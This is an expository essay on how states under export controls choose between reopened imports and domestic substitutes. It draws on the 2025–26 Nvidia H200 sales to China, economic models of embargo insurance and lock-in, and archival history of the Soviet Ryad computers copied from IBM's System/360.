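# How sanctioned states chose between reopened imports and their own computing programs

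## The choice a state faces when blocked technology is offered again

Export controls are laws that restrict which goods, software and technical knowledge may leave a country and who may receive them. Governments use them to keep a technology from a rival, and some later decide to offer it after all. By then the rival has often spent years and a lot of money developing its own version. It can go back to importing, continue with its own version, or do both. The Soviet Union faced some form of this choice with mainframe computers, India with supercomputers and China with airliners.

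China now faces this choice over the chips that run artificial intelligence (AI). In December 2025 President Donald Trump announced that Nvidia, the leading American designer of such chips, could sell a model named the H200 to approved Chinese customers. American officials licensed sales and Chinese technology firms wanted the chips, but eleven months later about 600,000 H200s were waiting in Hong Kong because Beijing had withheld approval for large-scale imports, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* (2026). Then, on November 17, Nvidia's interim chief executive, Colette Kress, told investors that the company had stopped shipping licensed chips of this family to China. She gave no reason and did not say whether the halt was permanent, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026). A buyer has to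 consider from the start that such an offer may be withdrawn.

### Denial, reopening and three outcomes

A *denial* is a supplier government's refusal to let firms export a technology to a given buyer. A *reopening* is a later decision by that government to allow some or all of the blocked sales, often with conditions. A reopening can be just a change in how officials review licence applications, as it was for the H200. Until January 2026, US officials worked under a "presumption of denial", refusing applications unless the applicant gave them a strong reason not to. The Bureau of Industry and Security, the US Commerce Department office that runs export controls, replaced this with case-by-case review in its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026). Officials could still refuse any individual application.

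A *domestic substitute* is a home-made product meant to replace the blocked import, though many contain foreign parts. One example is the Ascend 910C, an AI chip from the Chinese company Huawei. In a letter to the US commerce secretary, the House Select Committee on China (2025) wrote that Huawei could meet Chinese demand only by illegally obtaining chips from Taiwan. The letter is advocacy, since the committee takes a side in the American argument over chip sales, but substitutes with foreign cores are fairly common in the older cases too.

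Three outcomes can follow a reopening. In a *return*, the buyer takes the imports and lets its substitute lapse. In *persistence*, the buyer refuses all or nearly all of the imports and relies on its substitute. On a *dual track*, the buyer takes imports and keeps funding its substitute. A government that admits a few foreign machines could fall under persistence or dual track, depending on how many imports one allows under persistence. A dual track whose budget shrinks every year is a slow return, and nobody may notice until the design team has dispersed.

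Export controls are narrower than broad sanctions, which can freeze a state's foreign assets, cut its banks off from international payments and forbid nearly all trade. A state under export controls alone, as China is with advanced chips, still has money and trading partners and lacks only particular goods. A state under broad sanctions may be unable to pay even for goods the supplier is willing to license, so relaxing one rule does little for it. Here, "sanctioned" covers both kinds of state, because both have the same reason to start building a substitute.

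Much of the historical evidence comes from the Cold War, when Western governments coordinated their denials through CoCom, the Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls. The United States and its allies founded it without a treaty in late 1949, after the first Soviet nuclear test, and disbanded it on March 31, 1994. The members, 17 governments by the end, kept three lists of controlled items: one for nuclear equipment, one for munitions and an industrial list for "dual-use" goods, which have both civilian and military uses. The industrial list covered computers and semiconductors. Decisions needed unanimity, so a single member could block another's sale. The members revised the lists every few years, and a machine removed from them could be legally exported, so imports could reopen to an Eastern buyer through a routine revision. Enforcement was weak. CoCom had 14 staff in the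 1980s and could not impose fines, and Soviet intelligence officers set up dummy companies to buy restricted goods. Its successor, the Wassenaar Arrangement of 1996, gives members no veto over one another's exports, and the present controls on chips for China rest mainly on American law.

### Who wants what

"China refused the chips" is a convenient phrase, and it hides at least four parties whose interests differ.

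The supplier government weighs security against trade and influence. In the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Department of Commerce Revises License Review Policy for Semiconductors Exported to China* (2026), Jeffrey Kessler, the Commerce Department's under secretary for industry and security, defended the H200 decision by saying that controlled sales "will strengthen the American technology ecosystem". The usual reasoning behind such claims is that engineers who build on American chips and software will find it hard to switch. Supplier governments are seldom united, though. In its letter, the House committee stressed how well the existing controls were working, while Nvidia's then chief executive, Jensen Huang, spent months lobbying for looser controls.

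The importing government wants computing power now and a domestic industry later, but imports that supply the computing power can hurt the industry. *Game-changer?* (Feng, 2026) cites analysts who thought Beijing was preparing to admit some H200 chips to ease a shortage temporarily, and that self-sufficiency remained its aim.

The users are the internet companies, and in the older cases the weather services and research laboratories, that need the technology for their work. They mostly want the best machine they can get soon. Prices are a rough measure of this demand. One person familiar with the market told Reuters that a server with eight H200s was on offer in mainland China for more than 6 million yuan at the end of October 2026, about three times its price a year earlier. A firm willing to pay that much is not yet satisfied with the domestic alternative.

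When a state is denied foreign technology, its domestic producers gain customers who would otherwise have bought abroad. Reopened imports threaten to take those customers away, but the threat is smaller if the producers can already sell everything they make. The House committee's letter cites a November 2025 *Wall Street Journal* report that China's government was rationing the capacity of SMIC, the country's main contract chipmaker. A producer with more demand than it can meet loses few orders to imports in the short run, though it may still worry about losing orders three years later.

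These roles can overlap. Huawei both makes AI chips and uses them, and in the Soviet economy the producers belonged to the state.

### What a reopening looks like

A supplier that reopens a blocked trade usually still holds something back. Recent American policy toward China includes most of the known ways of doing this.

One way to reopen sales is to offer a weaker model. Nvidia made its H20 chip less powerful than its best products to comply with the export controls. OPB's *Trump says Nvidia will hand the U.S. 15% of its H20 chip* (2025) quotes Trump calling the chip "obsolete" in August 2025, when he agreed to release it for sale to China. The remark gave Chinese buyers reason to doubt the chip's value.

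The seller's government can also limit the quantity. Under the January 2026 rule, total shipments of a chip to China and Macau may not exceed 50% of the number shipped for use in the United States. Washington also approved buyers by name, ten of them according to Reuters. James (2026), in *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*, understood that each could buy up to 100,000 chips, but that most of each company's allowance must stay outside the mainland. Ten such allowances would put the ceiling near a million chips. The buyer's side can attach conditions too.

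A supplier can also watch how the buyer uses the product. When the United States licensed a few large supercomputers to doubtful destinations during the Cold War, it could require resident monitors, who controlled access to the machine and checked what ran on it. Posting monitors is impractical for several hundred thousand chips, so the 2026 rule makes the recipient responsible for screening its customers and preventing unauthorised remote use. The exporter must list remote users based in or owned from China, Russia, Iran and several other countries. An independent American laboratory must also test samples from each shipment to confirm that the chips are no more powerful than the exporter declared.

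Trump said that Nvidia would pay the US government 15% of its revenue from H20 sales in China, down from an opening demand of 20%. In late August 2025 Kress, then Nvidia's chief financial officer, said that the government expected the 15% but that no published regulation required it (Fortune, 2025). For the H200, the administration imposed a firmer requirement. A White House proclamation of January 2026 put a 25% duty on imports of certain advanced chips, exempting those headed to American data centers. The duty applies to Chinese orders because the chips pass through the United States. The Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC makes the H200 in Taiwan, but the easier licence policy covers only exports from the United States, where the laboratory tests must also take place. Chips for Chinese customers therefore enter the United States, incur the duty and are then re-exported. The US Constitution forbids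 taxes on exports, and charging the duty on import avoids that clause, at least on its face.

### The chips themselves

An *AI accelerator* is a chip built for the parallel arithmetic that AI models need. Most of that arithmetic is multiplying large tables of numbers, which splits into many small, independent calculations. An accelerator handles thousands of these at a time, compared with a few on an ordinary processor.

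Developers use accelerators for two jobs. In *training*, they feed a model large amounts of text or other data and adjust its internal numbers, often many billions of them, to improve its predictions. Training a leading model occupies thousands of linked chips for weeks or months. *Inference* is running the finished model to answer a question or carry out a task. Each answer takes little computing, but a popular service must produce millions. A buyer can import chips for one job and use domestic chips for the other. In July 2026, Chinese officials were prepared to admit limited numbers of H200s for training but wanted firms to favor Chinese processors for inference, according to a report in the technology publication The Information that Reuters relayed.

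An accelerator's usefulness depends on how fast it can get data from memory as well as how fast it can calculate. *High-bandwidth memory*, a stack of memory chips placed right beside the processor, supplies data much faster than ordinary memory. It matters most for inference, where the chip must reread the model's stored numbers for each small piece of text it produces. It is also hard to make. According to the House committee's letter, American controls on this memory and on chipmaking equipment have prevented SMIC and the memory maker CXMT from producing the key components of advanced AI chips at scale.

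Analysts compare stocks of different chips by converting them into *H100-equivalents*, after the Nvidia H100, an accelerator released in 2022. The simplest conversion uses "total processing performance", the measure in the American rules, which multiplies a chip's speed by the precision of its calculations. The H100 scores about 15,800. The H200 has the same processor with larger and faster memory, so it gets the same score and counts as one H100-equivalent. The H20 scores about 2,370, or 0.15 of an H100, so a million H20s come to 150,000 H100-equivalents. That figure is fair for training but understates the H20's value for inference, because its memory delivers about 4,000 gigabytes per second against the H100's 3,350, and it can match the H100 on some inference work. Totals in H100-equivalents therefore depend on which conversion the analyst used.

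### Why a forecaster needs to know the outcome

Suppose that Chinese factories would make chips worth 1 million H100-equivalents in some year if no imports came in, and that a reopening brings in another 500,000. The total is 1.5 million only if the imports do not reduce domestic output. The domestic output lost for each unit imported is the *displacement*, and if it is one half, the total is 1.25 million. If it is one, China ends the year with the same 1 million it would have had without the imports. If it is above one, which could happen if the return of imports leaves the domestic program without the money for its next factory, China ends up with less computing power than if the denial had continued, probably some years later. Under persistence, almost none of the 500,000 would be added. These totals differ by enough to change a judgment about how many large AI models Chinese firms can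 train or how widely they can offer them. The licensing rules alone do not settle which total is right, so a forecaster also needs a view on what the buyer will do.

### The trouble with the evidence

There are few historical cases on which to base a view of this choice. A state must have lost access to an important technology, built a substitute, and then received a real offer of the original. Seven episodes, ranging from mainframes to airliners over more than half a century, fit that description closely enough to be worth studying. They are too few to yield a meaningful percentage.

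Many of these programs are also the subject of national legends. The engineers who built a substitute, and the ministers who funded it, have reason to remember a story in which foreign refusal spurred the country to act. The popular account of India's supercomputers follows this pattern and tends to leave out that India did receive a machine from Cray, the American manufacturer. Memoirs and anniversary speeches are therefore weak evidence of why a program continued or ended. Budgets, licence files and delivery records are better evidence, where they survive.

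Suppliers do not reopen sales at random. A government has less reason to keep blocking a product once the buyer can get something similar elsewhere, and American regulations partly reflect this. The set of controls that the Bureau of Industry and Security amended for the H200 also provides case-by-case review where an unrestricted foreign-made item does the same job. A substitute that survives a reopening may therefore have been strong already, and its strength may be the reason for the reopening. A reader who sees only the survival could wrongly conclude that substitutes generally withstand renewed imports, because the weak ones never prompted an offer.

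Finally, imports are rarely reopened completely, so it is hard to tell what the buyer chose. The H200 became eligible for case-by-case licences in January 2026, but in July Kessler told Congress that only a "very small quantity" had reached mainland China and Hong Kong (Quaggin, 2026, *US says Nvidia’s H200 exports to China remain ‘trivial’ despite approvals*). By late August Beijing was letting some in under its own case-by-case import licences, and in November Nvidia stopped shipping. Nvidia recorded $2.4 billion of licensed sales of this chip family to China in the quarter that ended on October 25, but a chip can count as sold while sitting unused in Hong Kong.

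## What economic theory predicts about returning to imports

A state may pay extra to keep buying an inferior domestic product after a better import becomes available again. It may expect the domestic product to become competitive eventually, or want protection in case the foreign supplier refuses to sell again. These two motives lead to different predictions, and politics can override both, depending on who pays and who profits.

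### Learning by doing and the infant industry

*Learning by doing* lowers a producer's cost per unit as its total output grows, because engineers trace faults, fewer units fail inspection and workers get quicker. A newcomer competing with experienced foreign firms has to charge more than they do, so it sells little and learns little. Alexander Hamilton and Friedrich List argued about two centuries ago that a state should protect such an "infant industry" until it matures. John Stuart Mill accepted this on condition that the protection was temporary and the industry could later survive without it. Charles Bastable added that the eventual gains had to exceed the whole cost of protection.

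Melitz (2005), in *When and how should infant industries be protected?*, put these tests into a formal model. The whole domestic industry learns from each firm's output, but the firm considers only its own current costs, so it produces too little. If the starting cost is so high that no customer wants the domestic product at the free-trade price, firms produce nothing, however much they could have learned. The best policy is a subsidy that starts large and shrinks to zero as learning ends, or in some cases no protection.

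An export denial shelters an infant industry even if the buyer's government does nothing. During the Napoleonic blockade, French cotton spinning shifted north to the areas best shielded from British competition, according to the American Economic Association (2017). Reopening imports removes that shelter. Bastable's test should then count only future costs and gains, because nobody can recover money already spent. A domestic substitute that has nearly caught up may need no help, but one that is far behind a foreign product that improves every year probably fails the test. On the infant-industry argument alone, the state should stop supporting it.

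### Insurance against the next cutoff

Some states keep substitutes that they never expect to be competitive. Arad and Hillman (1979) modelled this case in *Embargo threat, learning and departure from comparative advantage*. Their example was whether Israel, which already built the Kfir fighter-bomber, should also build its successor for the 1980s or count on imports. In the model, the country is certain to have access to imports in the first period but may face an embargo in the second. Home production always costs more than imports, so without the threat of an embargo the country would buy everything abroad. Producing some units in the first period, however, gives it experience that would reduce its losses in an embargo. The model implies that the government should expand home production until the certain loss on the last unit equals the probability of an embargo multiplied by the benefit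 that unit would bring in one.

In their model, a higher perceived chance of embargo always raises home production. Cheaper imports in the future leave it unchanged, because the experience gained from producing at home is useful only when there are no imports. A supplier that promises lower prices later therefore gives the buyer no reason to close its factory.

Invented numbers can illustrate the trade-off. Suppose a state needs 100 units a year of some technology, which cost 1 each to import and 2.5 each to make at home. To keep its factory running and its design team together, the state has to buy 30 domestic units a year. Each costs 1.5 more than an import, so keeping the domestic line costs an extra 45 a year. A renewed cutoff would cost the state 300 if it had let the line lapse, but 120 if it still had one to expand.

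The line therefore saves 180 in a year when a cutoff comes. Its extra cost of 45 a year is worth paying if the yearly chance of a cutoff exceeds 45/180, or 25%. Even one cutoff every five years, on average, would not be enough to justify the line. If learning has brought the domestic cost down to 1.75, though, the extra cost is only 22.5 a year and the threshold falls to 12.5%.

The same calculation can include persistence. Buying all 100 units at home costs 250 a year, or 175 at the lower domestic price. The calculation assumes, generously, that a cutoff would then cost the state nothing. The table gives the expected yearly cost of each choice, which is the cost of purchases plus the chance of a cutoff times the cost of a cutoff.

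| Yearly chance of a cutoff | Return | Dual track (domestic cost 2.5) | Persistence (2.5) | Dual track (domestic cost 1.75) | Persistence (1.75) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 130 | 157 | 250 | 134.5 | 175 |
| 20% | 160 | 169 | 250 | 146.5 | 175 |
| 50% | 250 | 205 | 250 | 182.5 | 175 |

When domestic units cost 2.5, the dual track is the cheapest choice for any risk between 25% and 87.5%. When they cost 1.75, that range falls to between 12.5% and about 44%, and persistence is cheapest at higher risks. A better substitute therefore makes return less likely and persistence more attractive relative to the dual track.

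The dual track can beat both pure choices because the first 30 domestic units prevent 60% of the loss from a cutoff, while the other 70 prevent only 40%. In this set-up, it is the cheapest choice at some level of risk only if the share of purchases that the line needs is smaller than the share of the loss that it prevents. If the line needed 60 units a year, the dual track would not be cheapest at any level of risk. Much therefore depends on the smallest scale at which an industry can survive, which for some technologies may be most of the home market.

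The choice also affects how quickly the substitute improves. Suppose its cost falls by a fifth whenever total output doubles, and the line has made 100 units by the time imports reopen. Cutting the cost from 2.5 to 1.75 takes about 200 more units, which is two years of production if the state buys everything at home and nearly seven if it buys 30 a year. A dual track keeps the line running but can leave it further behind each year if the foreign product is improving faster.

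The example leaves out three factors. A government that fears a disaster more than it dislikes a steady expense would keep the line even if the risk of a cutoff were somewhat below 25%. A short cutoff costs less than a long one, so the decision depends on how long the buyer expects a cutoff to last. The buyer's choice can also change the chance of a cutoff.

### Dependence as a source of power

Albert Hirschman's *National Power and the Structure of Foreign Trade* (1945) explains why trade gives one state power over another. The book received little attention until the recent revival of interest in economic coercion (Eichengreen 2026). Hirschman's "influence effect" arises when a trade matters much more to one partner than to the other. The partner that could more easily do without the trade can threaten to stop it, and may not need to make the threat explicit. In the 1930s Germany cultivated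 this kind of dependence among the farming countries of southeastern Europe. It bought much of their produce and sold them industrial goods, but spread its own trade among several of them.

*Economic Power in International Trade* (2026) estimates that losing all trade with Russia would reduce Belarus's economic activity by over a tenth, while Russia would lose 0.6% or less. According to Harvard Gazette's *When global trade is about more than money* (2025), Ernest Liu and David Yang found that China has outsized influence over its trading partners and the United States has less than its size would suggest. Such overall measures can miss the power that comes from a single product, because a country can rank as strong and still need one component that only its rival's firms can supply.

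Hirschman later thought the book had made dependence look too permanent. In *Beyond asymmetry* (1978) he argued that the weaker country has far more reason than the stronger one to attend to the relationship, and so may work harder to escape it.

*A Theory of Economic Coercion and Fragmentation* (Clayton, Maggiori and Schreger, 2026) examines how countries might escape dependence on a dominant country. Its basic model concerns payment systems, which become more useful as more people use them. Each government first sets policies for its own firms and cannot change them afterwards. The dominant country then makes every foreign firm a take-it-or-leave-it offer: pay money or change its behavior to keep access to the dominant country's system. A firm accepts if it does at least as well as it would with its home system alone, so the dominant country demands enough to take the firm's whole gain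 from access.

The buyer's government anticipates that the foreign system will leave its firms no better off than the home system would, and that every firm using the foreign system makes the home one less useful. Its best policy is therefore to ban the foreign system and subsidize the home one, so the country persists with its own system instead of returning to imports. In the paper's general model, this result weakens to a tendency to move away from what the dominant country controls. The result depends on the supplier taking the entire gain from trade. A buyer that expects to keep part of the gain has a reason to import.

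The model also shows why a state may not need to end its dependence on a supplier completely. A supplier that controls 95% of some input has far more power than one that controls 85%, because the additional 10% available elsewhere gives a medium-sized buyer a workable alternative. In the numerical example, 30 domestic units out of 100 removed well over half of the damage. This is the theory's most encouraging result for a dual track, but it assumes that the alternative is a tolerable replacement.

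A domestic line may also prevent a cutoff, since a supplier gains less by threatening a buyer that can cope. ESSEC Knowledge's *Economic Decoupling and National Interest* summarizes a model by Besancenot and Vranceanu in which cutting dependence in advance makes a country's resistance credible, though this deters an attacker only when the two economies are moderately integrated. Suppose the chance of a cutoff is 10% with the line and 30% without it. An official who compares the 10% with the 25% threshold will close the line to save money, but the chance of a cutoff then rises to 30%, and the expected cost rises from 157 to 190.

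*The Fragmentation Paradox* (2025) links the risk of war to what each side would lose from it, and trade is a large part of that loss. Countries that cut trade to be safer can therefore make war more likely, because each side has less to lose.

### The promise not to cut sales again

To get the buyer to return to imports, the supplier has to bring the buyer's estimate of the risk below the threshold. In the example, the threshold is 25% while domestic units cost 2.5 and 12.5% once they cost 1.75. The longer a denial has lasted, the more convincing the supplier's promise has to be.

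An exporter's promise not to impose another embargo is hard to make credible because it is easy to give and may be tempting to break. Smith (1988), in *East-West Trade, Embargoes, and Expectations*, observed that an embargo works best for a country with a reputation for not using embargoes, since its customers have not prepared for one. Each use damages that reputation. He thought the United States had got "the worst of all possible worlds" because its frequent embargoes, imposed without its allies' support, had little effect and gave customers reason to prepare for more.

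Clayton and colleagues offer a theoretical solution to this problem. If the dominant country can bind itself to take only a small, fixed fraction of what access is worth to the buyer, buyers let its product in and both sides are better off than under a ban. They suggest that international organizations have served as such commitments. An export licence that officials can refuse case by case is nearly the opposite of such a commitment. The conditions on a sale also matter. If a 25% duty like the one on the H200 fell entirely on the buyer, the import price in the example would rise to 1.25, keeping the line would cost only 37.5 a year, and the threshold would drop from 25% to about 21%.

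### Lock-in through software and standards

A product's price doesn't include the cost of switching to it. *Artificial Intelligence as an Economic, Environmental, Geopolitical, and Social Transformation* (2026) notes that replacing a chip may mean rewriting software and retraining engineers, even where an equivalent chip exists on paper. Suppose this adds 0.5 per unit, spread over the product's life. If users still work with foreign software, a domestic unit effectively costs 3 and the threshold rises to 33%. If they rewrote everything for the domestic product during the denial, the import costs an extra 0.5 instead, and the threshold falls to about 17%. Lock-in can therefore favor either imports or domestic products, depending on how long the denial lasted and whether users switched or kept the old equipment going.

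Lock-in also makes a dual track harder to run. A platform with 30% of the users attracts fewer programmers and tools than one with 70%, so the domestic line may need many more customers than its factory alone would require. A government can reduce this problem by assigning all of one type of work to domestic machines, so that everyone doing it shares a platform.

### Why a government may ration imports that its firms want

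In the example with a 40% risk of cutoff, keeping the line saves the country an expected 72 a year before its cost. If 100 firms each need one unit and share any loss equally, the line is worth 0.72 a year to each, but buying a domestic unit costs a firm 1.5 extra. A firm would therefore do better to import even if its order alone decided whether the line survived. If the government requires every firm to buy 30% of its supply at home, each pays 0.45 a year for protection worth 0.72. The firms may lobby against this rule even though it leaves them better off. Arad and Hillman likewise noted that private firms would not take the embargo threat into account. Firms have even less reason to buy at home if the loss would fall on the army or the public.

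In *The Targets of Geoeconomic Coercion* (2026), Clayton, Maggiori and Schreger explain that a powerful foreign state can threaten firms one by one to exploit the difference between what a concession costs the firm and what it is worth to that state. A firm may agree to drop a domestic supplier because the harm to its country does not appear in its accounts.

A government can support domestic production with a subsidy or by restricting imports. Arad and Hillman preferred the subsidy because a tariff also raises the price for users. Melitz found a case for a quota, a fixed limit on the quantity of imports, because its protection falls automatically as domestic costs fall. Officials have to keep cutting a subsidy or tariff without knowing how fast the industry is learning. *Tradeable Import Certificates for Strategic Supply Security* (2026) proposes making import limits just strict enough that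 a foreign government could win no concession by threatening to cut supply. A country with a strong norm against yielding can set a looser limit.

Domestic producers gain from these rules, which in the example let them sell goods worth 75 a year that the market would not buy. They know better than the ministry whether the line needs 30 orders or could manage on 20, and they can exaggerate the danger of a cutoff. Melitz notes that interest groups can capture protection once it exists and make it difficult to adjust. Users lobby against the rules, with more success when they are few and large or are part of the state. Lobbying can therefore keep a line open when the risk of a cutoff is 5%, or close it when the risk is 40%.

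### Selling to weaken a rival's program

Some supplier governments have sold to a buyer because it was building a substitute, and American advocates of chip exports have made a similar argument. In this reasoning, the domestic line needs 30 orders a year. When imports return priced at 1 each, users switch away from the domestic product priced at 2.5, the line loses its orders and its engineers leave. The supplier gains 30 units of sales and raises the damage that a later cutoff would do from 120 to 300.

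Gallini (1984), in *Deterrence by market sharing*, showed that a firm may license its technology to a potential rival to reduce the rival's incentive to invent a better one. In the model by Clayton and colleagues, the dominant country likewise steers foreign firms away from their home systems, because its threats are stronger when the alternatives are weak.

A supplier can reopen exports to starve the buyer's domestic program of orders, but this works only if users are free to switch to imports. If the buyer's government guarantees the 30 orders, the domestic production line survives. Reopening also cuts the buyer's yearly bill from 250 under full denial to 145, and spending the 105 saved on the substitute would strengthen the program.

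A cap on sales can also keep the domestic producer in business. If the supplier allows only 60 units, the buyer has to get the other 40 at home, which is more than the domestic line needs to stay open. A government that limits exports for security reasons therefore undermines its own effort to drive that producer out.

What the supplier sells also matters. *A Dynamic Analysis of Licensing* (Choi, 1997) studies a "boomerang" effect, in which a firm that licenses its technology may later have to compete with the licensee. A finished machine teaches its buyer less than a licence with drawings and training, though engineers can still take it apart. If the supplier explains its strategy in public, the buyer has good reason to raise its estimate of the risk.

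Reopening sales is most likely to deprive a domestic substitute of customers early on, while it is expensive and its users still depend on foreign software. But most of a government's reasons to reopen sales, such as the arrival of a decent substitute, arise only later.

### Predictions that evidence could refute

The cutoff model can fit almost any outcome if the analyst infers the risk from the state's choice, concluding that a state feared a cutoff because it kept its own computer line, or did not because it closed the line. To test the model, a historian needs the price gap at the time and evidence from planning papers or budget debates of what officials expected before they chose.

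A state should return to imports when the gap between foreign and domestic computers is wide and its officials think another cutoff unlikely. If it instead funds a full domestic program for years under those conditions, that would count against the insurance motive and point to lobbying or national pride. Spending on any domestic line it keeps should also rise after a new denial and fall after a settlement. If spending never responds to such changes in risk, the state is probably not paying for insurance.

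Theory predicts that the same buyer will treat different goods differently. Philip Hanson reported that Soviet trade figures from the 1970s seemed to show a deliberate effort to reduce reliance on Western technology but no effort to restrain grain imports. Smith suggested, as one possible reading, that Soviet planners felt more exposed to pressure over technology. The United States did embargo grain after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan. But grain is easy to buy from other suppliers, so the planners could have been wrong about the chance of a cutoff and still right about which cutoff would do more harm.

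Economic theory predicts that users will return to imports quickly if the government leaves the choice to them, even if it would prefer that they didn't. If users refused a cheaper and better import without being told to, that would be strong evidence that they were locked in to the domestic product.

Reopening imports should shrink a domestic industry only if the industry has unsold capacity and no guaranteed buyers. If domestic output fell sharply after a reopening even though the state had kept up its orders, the cause would have to be something else, perhaps engineers leaving for better jobs or ministers losing interest.

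## Archival evidence on the Soviet bloc's copies of IBM mainframes

A mainframe is a large central computer that serves a whole organization. From the early 1970s, the Soviet Union and its East European allies based nearly all the general-purpose computers they developed on designs that IBM had announced in 1964. The Soviets called this family Ryad ("row") or ES EVM, for Unified System of Electronic Computers. It was a domestic substitute for Western computers, whose sale CoCom restricted. Western governments loosened those restrictions around 1970, tightened them again at the end of the decade and dropped many of them from 1990. Soviet officials therefore had to decide twice how much to import while they had a substitute of their own.

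The Soviet government's decree of December 1967, which historians could not read in full until 2025, does not fit well with the account many Soviet engineers give. They say the government abandoned a strong domestic industry that month to copy an American machine.

### Many designs, few computers

In the mid-1960s, 26 Soviet institutes and design bureaus were developing computers and related equipment, and more than 30 factories were making them. These figures come from the Russian Virtual Computer Museum's *Historic Review on the ES Computers Family*, by V. V. Przhijalkovskiy, Ryad's chief designer from 1977 to 1990. The designers shared no standards, so a program or a tape drive for one model was often useless with another. The Ural computers, which Bashir Rameev designed in Penza, came closest to a compatible family, but they were only partly compatible, and the largest model performed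 only 100,000 operations per second.

The best Soviet machine was the BESM-6, from Sergei Lebedev's institute in Moscow. *A Tale of the Mirror World, Part 2*, a history for general readers, puts it at ten times the speed of any earlier Soviet computer. The fastest American machines, from Control Data, were a little over twice as fast as the BESM-6. Lebedev's team achieved the BESM-6's speed with separate transistors, while Western firms were moving to integrated circuits, which put many transistors on one chip. But Soviet factories built only about 350 BESM-6s over twenty years.

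In 1967 the Soviet Union had 1,470 computers in use and the United States had more than 40,000, according to Communist Party files that the historians Bodrova and Kalinov cite in *On the Fate of Computing Equipment Production and Automated Control Systems Creation*. Mstislav Keldysh, president of the Academy of Sciences, warned that the United States made 22 times as many computers as the Soviet Union, with 65 times the combined power. Soviet software was probably in worse shape. In September 1969 the mathematician Anatoly Dorodnitsyn told the State Committee on Science and Technology that the Soviet stock of programs was about equal to the American stock of 1960.

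### Three options

*Production of Computing Technology in USSR* (Bodrova, Kalinov and Krasivskaya, 2026) reports three proposals for closing the gap, found in a Central Committee file. The country could put all its resources into its own designs, buy the most modern foreign machines and copy them, or manufacture under licence with purchased drawings, equipment and software. Officials judged licensing cheapest and quickest, and the Ministry of Radio Industry, which ran many of the computer factories, persuaded the leadership that it was the way to get a modern family of compatible computers. The government copied foreign machines instead, mainly because it never obtained the licence.

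Native design had the weakest advocates, at least for a compatible family of computers. The ministry first asked Lebedev's institute to plan one, in 1966, but rejected its report on the ground that the institute was not interested. Accounts differ on what Lebedev wanted. *Minding the Gap* (Cappiello 2010) describes Lebedev as a lifelong isolationist who opposed importing foreign technology. According to an editor's note in the museum's history, Lebedev was among those who wanted a series based on the machines of Germany's Siemens or Britain's ICL. In both accounts, copying IBM was not Lebedev's preference.

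Mikhail Sulim, who ran the ministry's computer directorate and later became deputy minister, wanted a Western European partner. France looked promising because President Charles de Gaulle was pursuing policies independent of Washington. But V. K. Levin, who led the Ryad pilot project in 1967, recalls in the Russian Virtual Computer Museum's *An Essay on forming the Unified System of Electronic Computers (Part I)* that the French never made a workable proposal. That left ICL and Siemens, which both sold computers based on the Spectra 70, a line from the American company RCA that closely followed IBM's System/360.

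The main advocates of copying the System/360 itself were Levin's team and the programmers at the Institute of Applied Mathematics under M. R. Shura-Bura. They wanted the software that IBM and its customers had already written, which included operating systems, translators for programming languages and thousands of working programs. A Soviet machine that accepted the same instructions might run it.

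### When the government decided

Cappiello, like many memoirists, dates the choice to copy IBM mainframes to December 1967. The CIA thought that the final decision came in 1969, and Levin agrees. Przhijalkovskiy's chronology lists several decisions, which reconciles the two dates.

| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| January 27, 1967 | A commission under Dorodnitsyn recommends IBM's System/360 architecture for Ryad |
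| Summer 1967 | Levin's team completes a pilot project on that basis |
| December 30, 1967 | The Council of Ministers issues decree No. 1180-420, which covers Ryad and a large expansion of computer production |
| January 1969 | Chief designers from the bloc adopt the System/360 as their common basis |
| December 1969 | The radio industry minister, Valery Kalmykov, rejects a switch to the ICL and Siemens design |

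Engineers were basing their designs on IBM's from 1967, but the government could still have changed course until the end of 1969, so December 1969 is the better date for its decision to copy IBM.

Bodrova, Kalinov and Krasivskaya (2025), in *The Decree of the Council of Ministers of the USSR*, read the 1967 decree and found plans for rapid domestic growth. Ministers wanted computing output to rise from 432 million rubles in 1968 to 758 million in 1970 and 2.1 billion in 1975. Native models such as the BESM-6, the Urals and the Minsk series were to stay in production. For imports, ministers set aside only 3 to 4 million rubles in foreign currency, to buy samples of chip-making equipment. They also ordered talks on licences for some peripheral devices, which store data or move it in and out of a computer. Cappiello, who wrote before the text was open, had concluded instead that the government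 diverted resources from domestic research to foreign hardware and licences.

The instrument-building ministry was already copying IBM before the radio ministry's choice made copying the policy of the whole bloc. The decree lists the M-1000, M-2000 and M-3000 among the machines for the instrument-building ministry to make. In June 1969, Holland wrote in the RAND Corporation's *Soviet Cybernetics Review* (Vol. 3, No. 6) that these three were the first concrete evidence of Soviet machines that could run System/360 programs.

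### Why ICL lost

In August and September 1969 Rameev, by then the deputy chief designer in charge of software, proposed that Ryad switch to the ICL and Siemens version of the architecture. Soviet institutes could obtain those computers, and the Europeans were ready to help. Sulim agreed. The chief designer, Shura-Bura's institute and the Minsk design group objected that the teams had already written much of the documentation around IBM's design and that allied governments had agreed to it. They also thought that IBM had far more software and that they could get it despite the embargo. The Yerevan institute in Armenia did not object to the switch but warned of long delays.

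Levin also gives financial and political reasons for copying IBM. Until the end of 1969 the Soviet government was considering licences from ICL and Siemens, whose prices were lower than IBM's, but it did not provide the foreign currency in time. Relations with the West were also unstable after the invasion of Czechoslovakia in 1968. Meanwhile, Soviet bookshops were selling translations of IBM's manuals. Rameev and Sulim both left the project over the choice of system, though Levin thinks the dispute mattered little because the rival systems were nearly alike.

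Bodrova and colleagues suspect that the ministry chose as it did in 1967 mostly because the state needed money for new oil and gas fields in Western Siberia and Mangyshlak, and also because copying had worked before and promised quick results. That is a reasonable inference, but the working papers behind the decree were still closed in 2025, so outside researchers cannot check it. Cappiello met a similar obstacle in Washington, where officials had redacted or reclassified many of the files on technology exports. The missing evidence matters for the insurance model, which depends on how likely Soviet officials thought a further cutoff was. The published documents contain plenty about the technology gap but almost nothing about how officials judged that risk.

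The documents fit the lock-in argument. Soviet users had so few programs that they lost little by changing to a foreign architecture, and they stood to gain IBM's library of programs.

### What the engineers copied

Programs depend on a computer's *architecture*, which is the set of instructions it accepts and the way it lays out data in memory. Two machines with the same architecture can run the same program even if their circuits are completely different. IBM had used this to sell small and large System/360 models that ran the same software.

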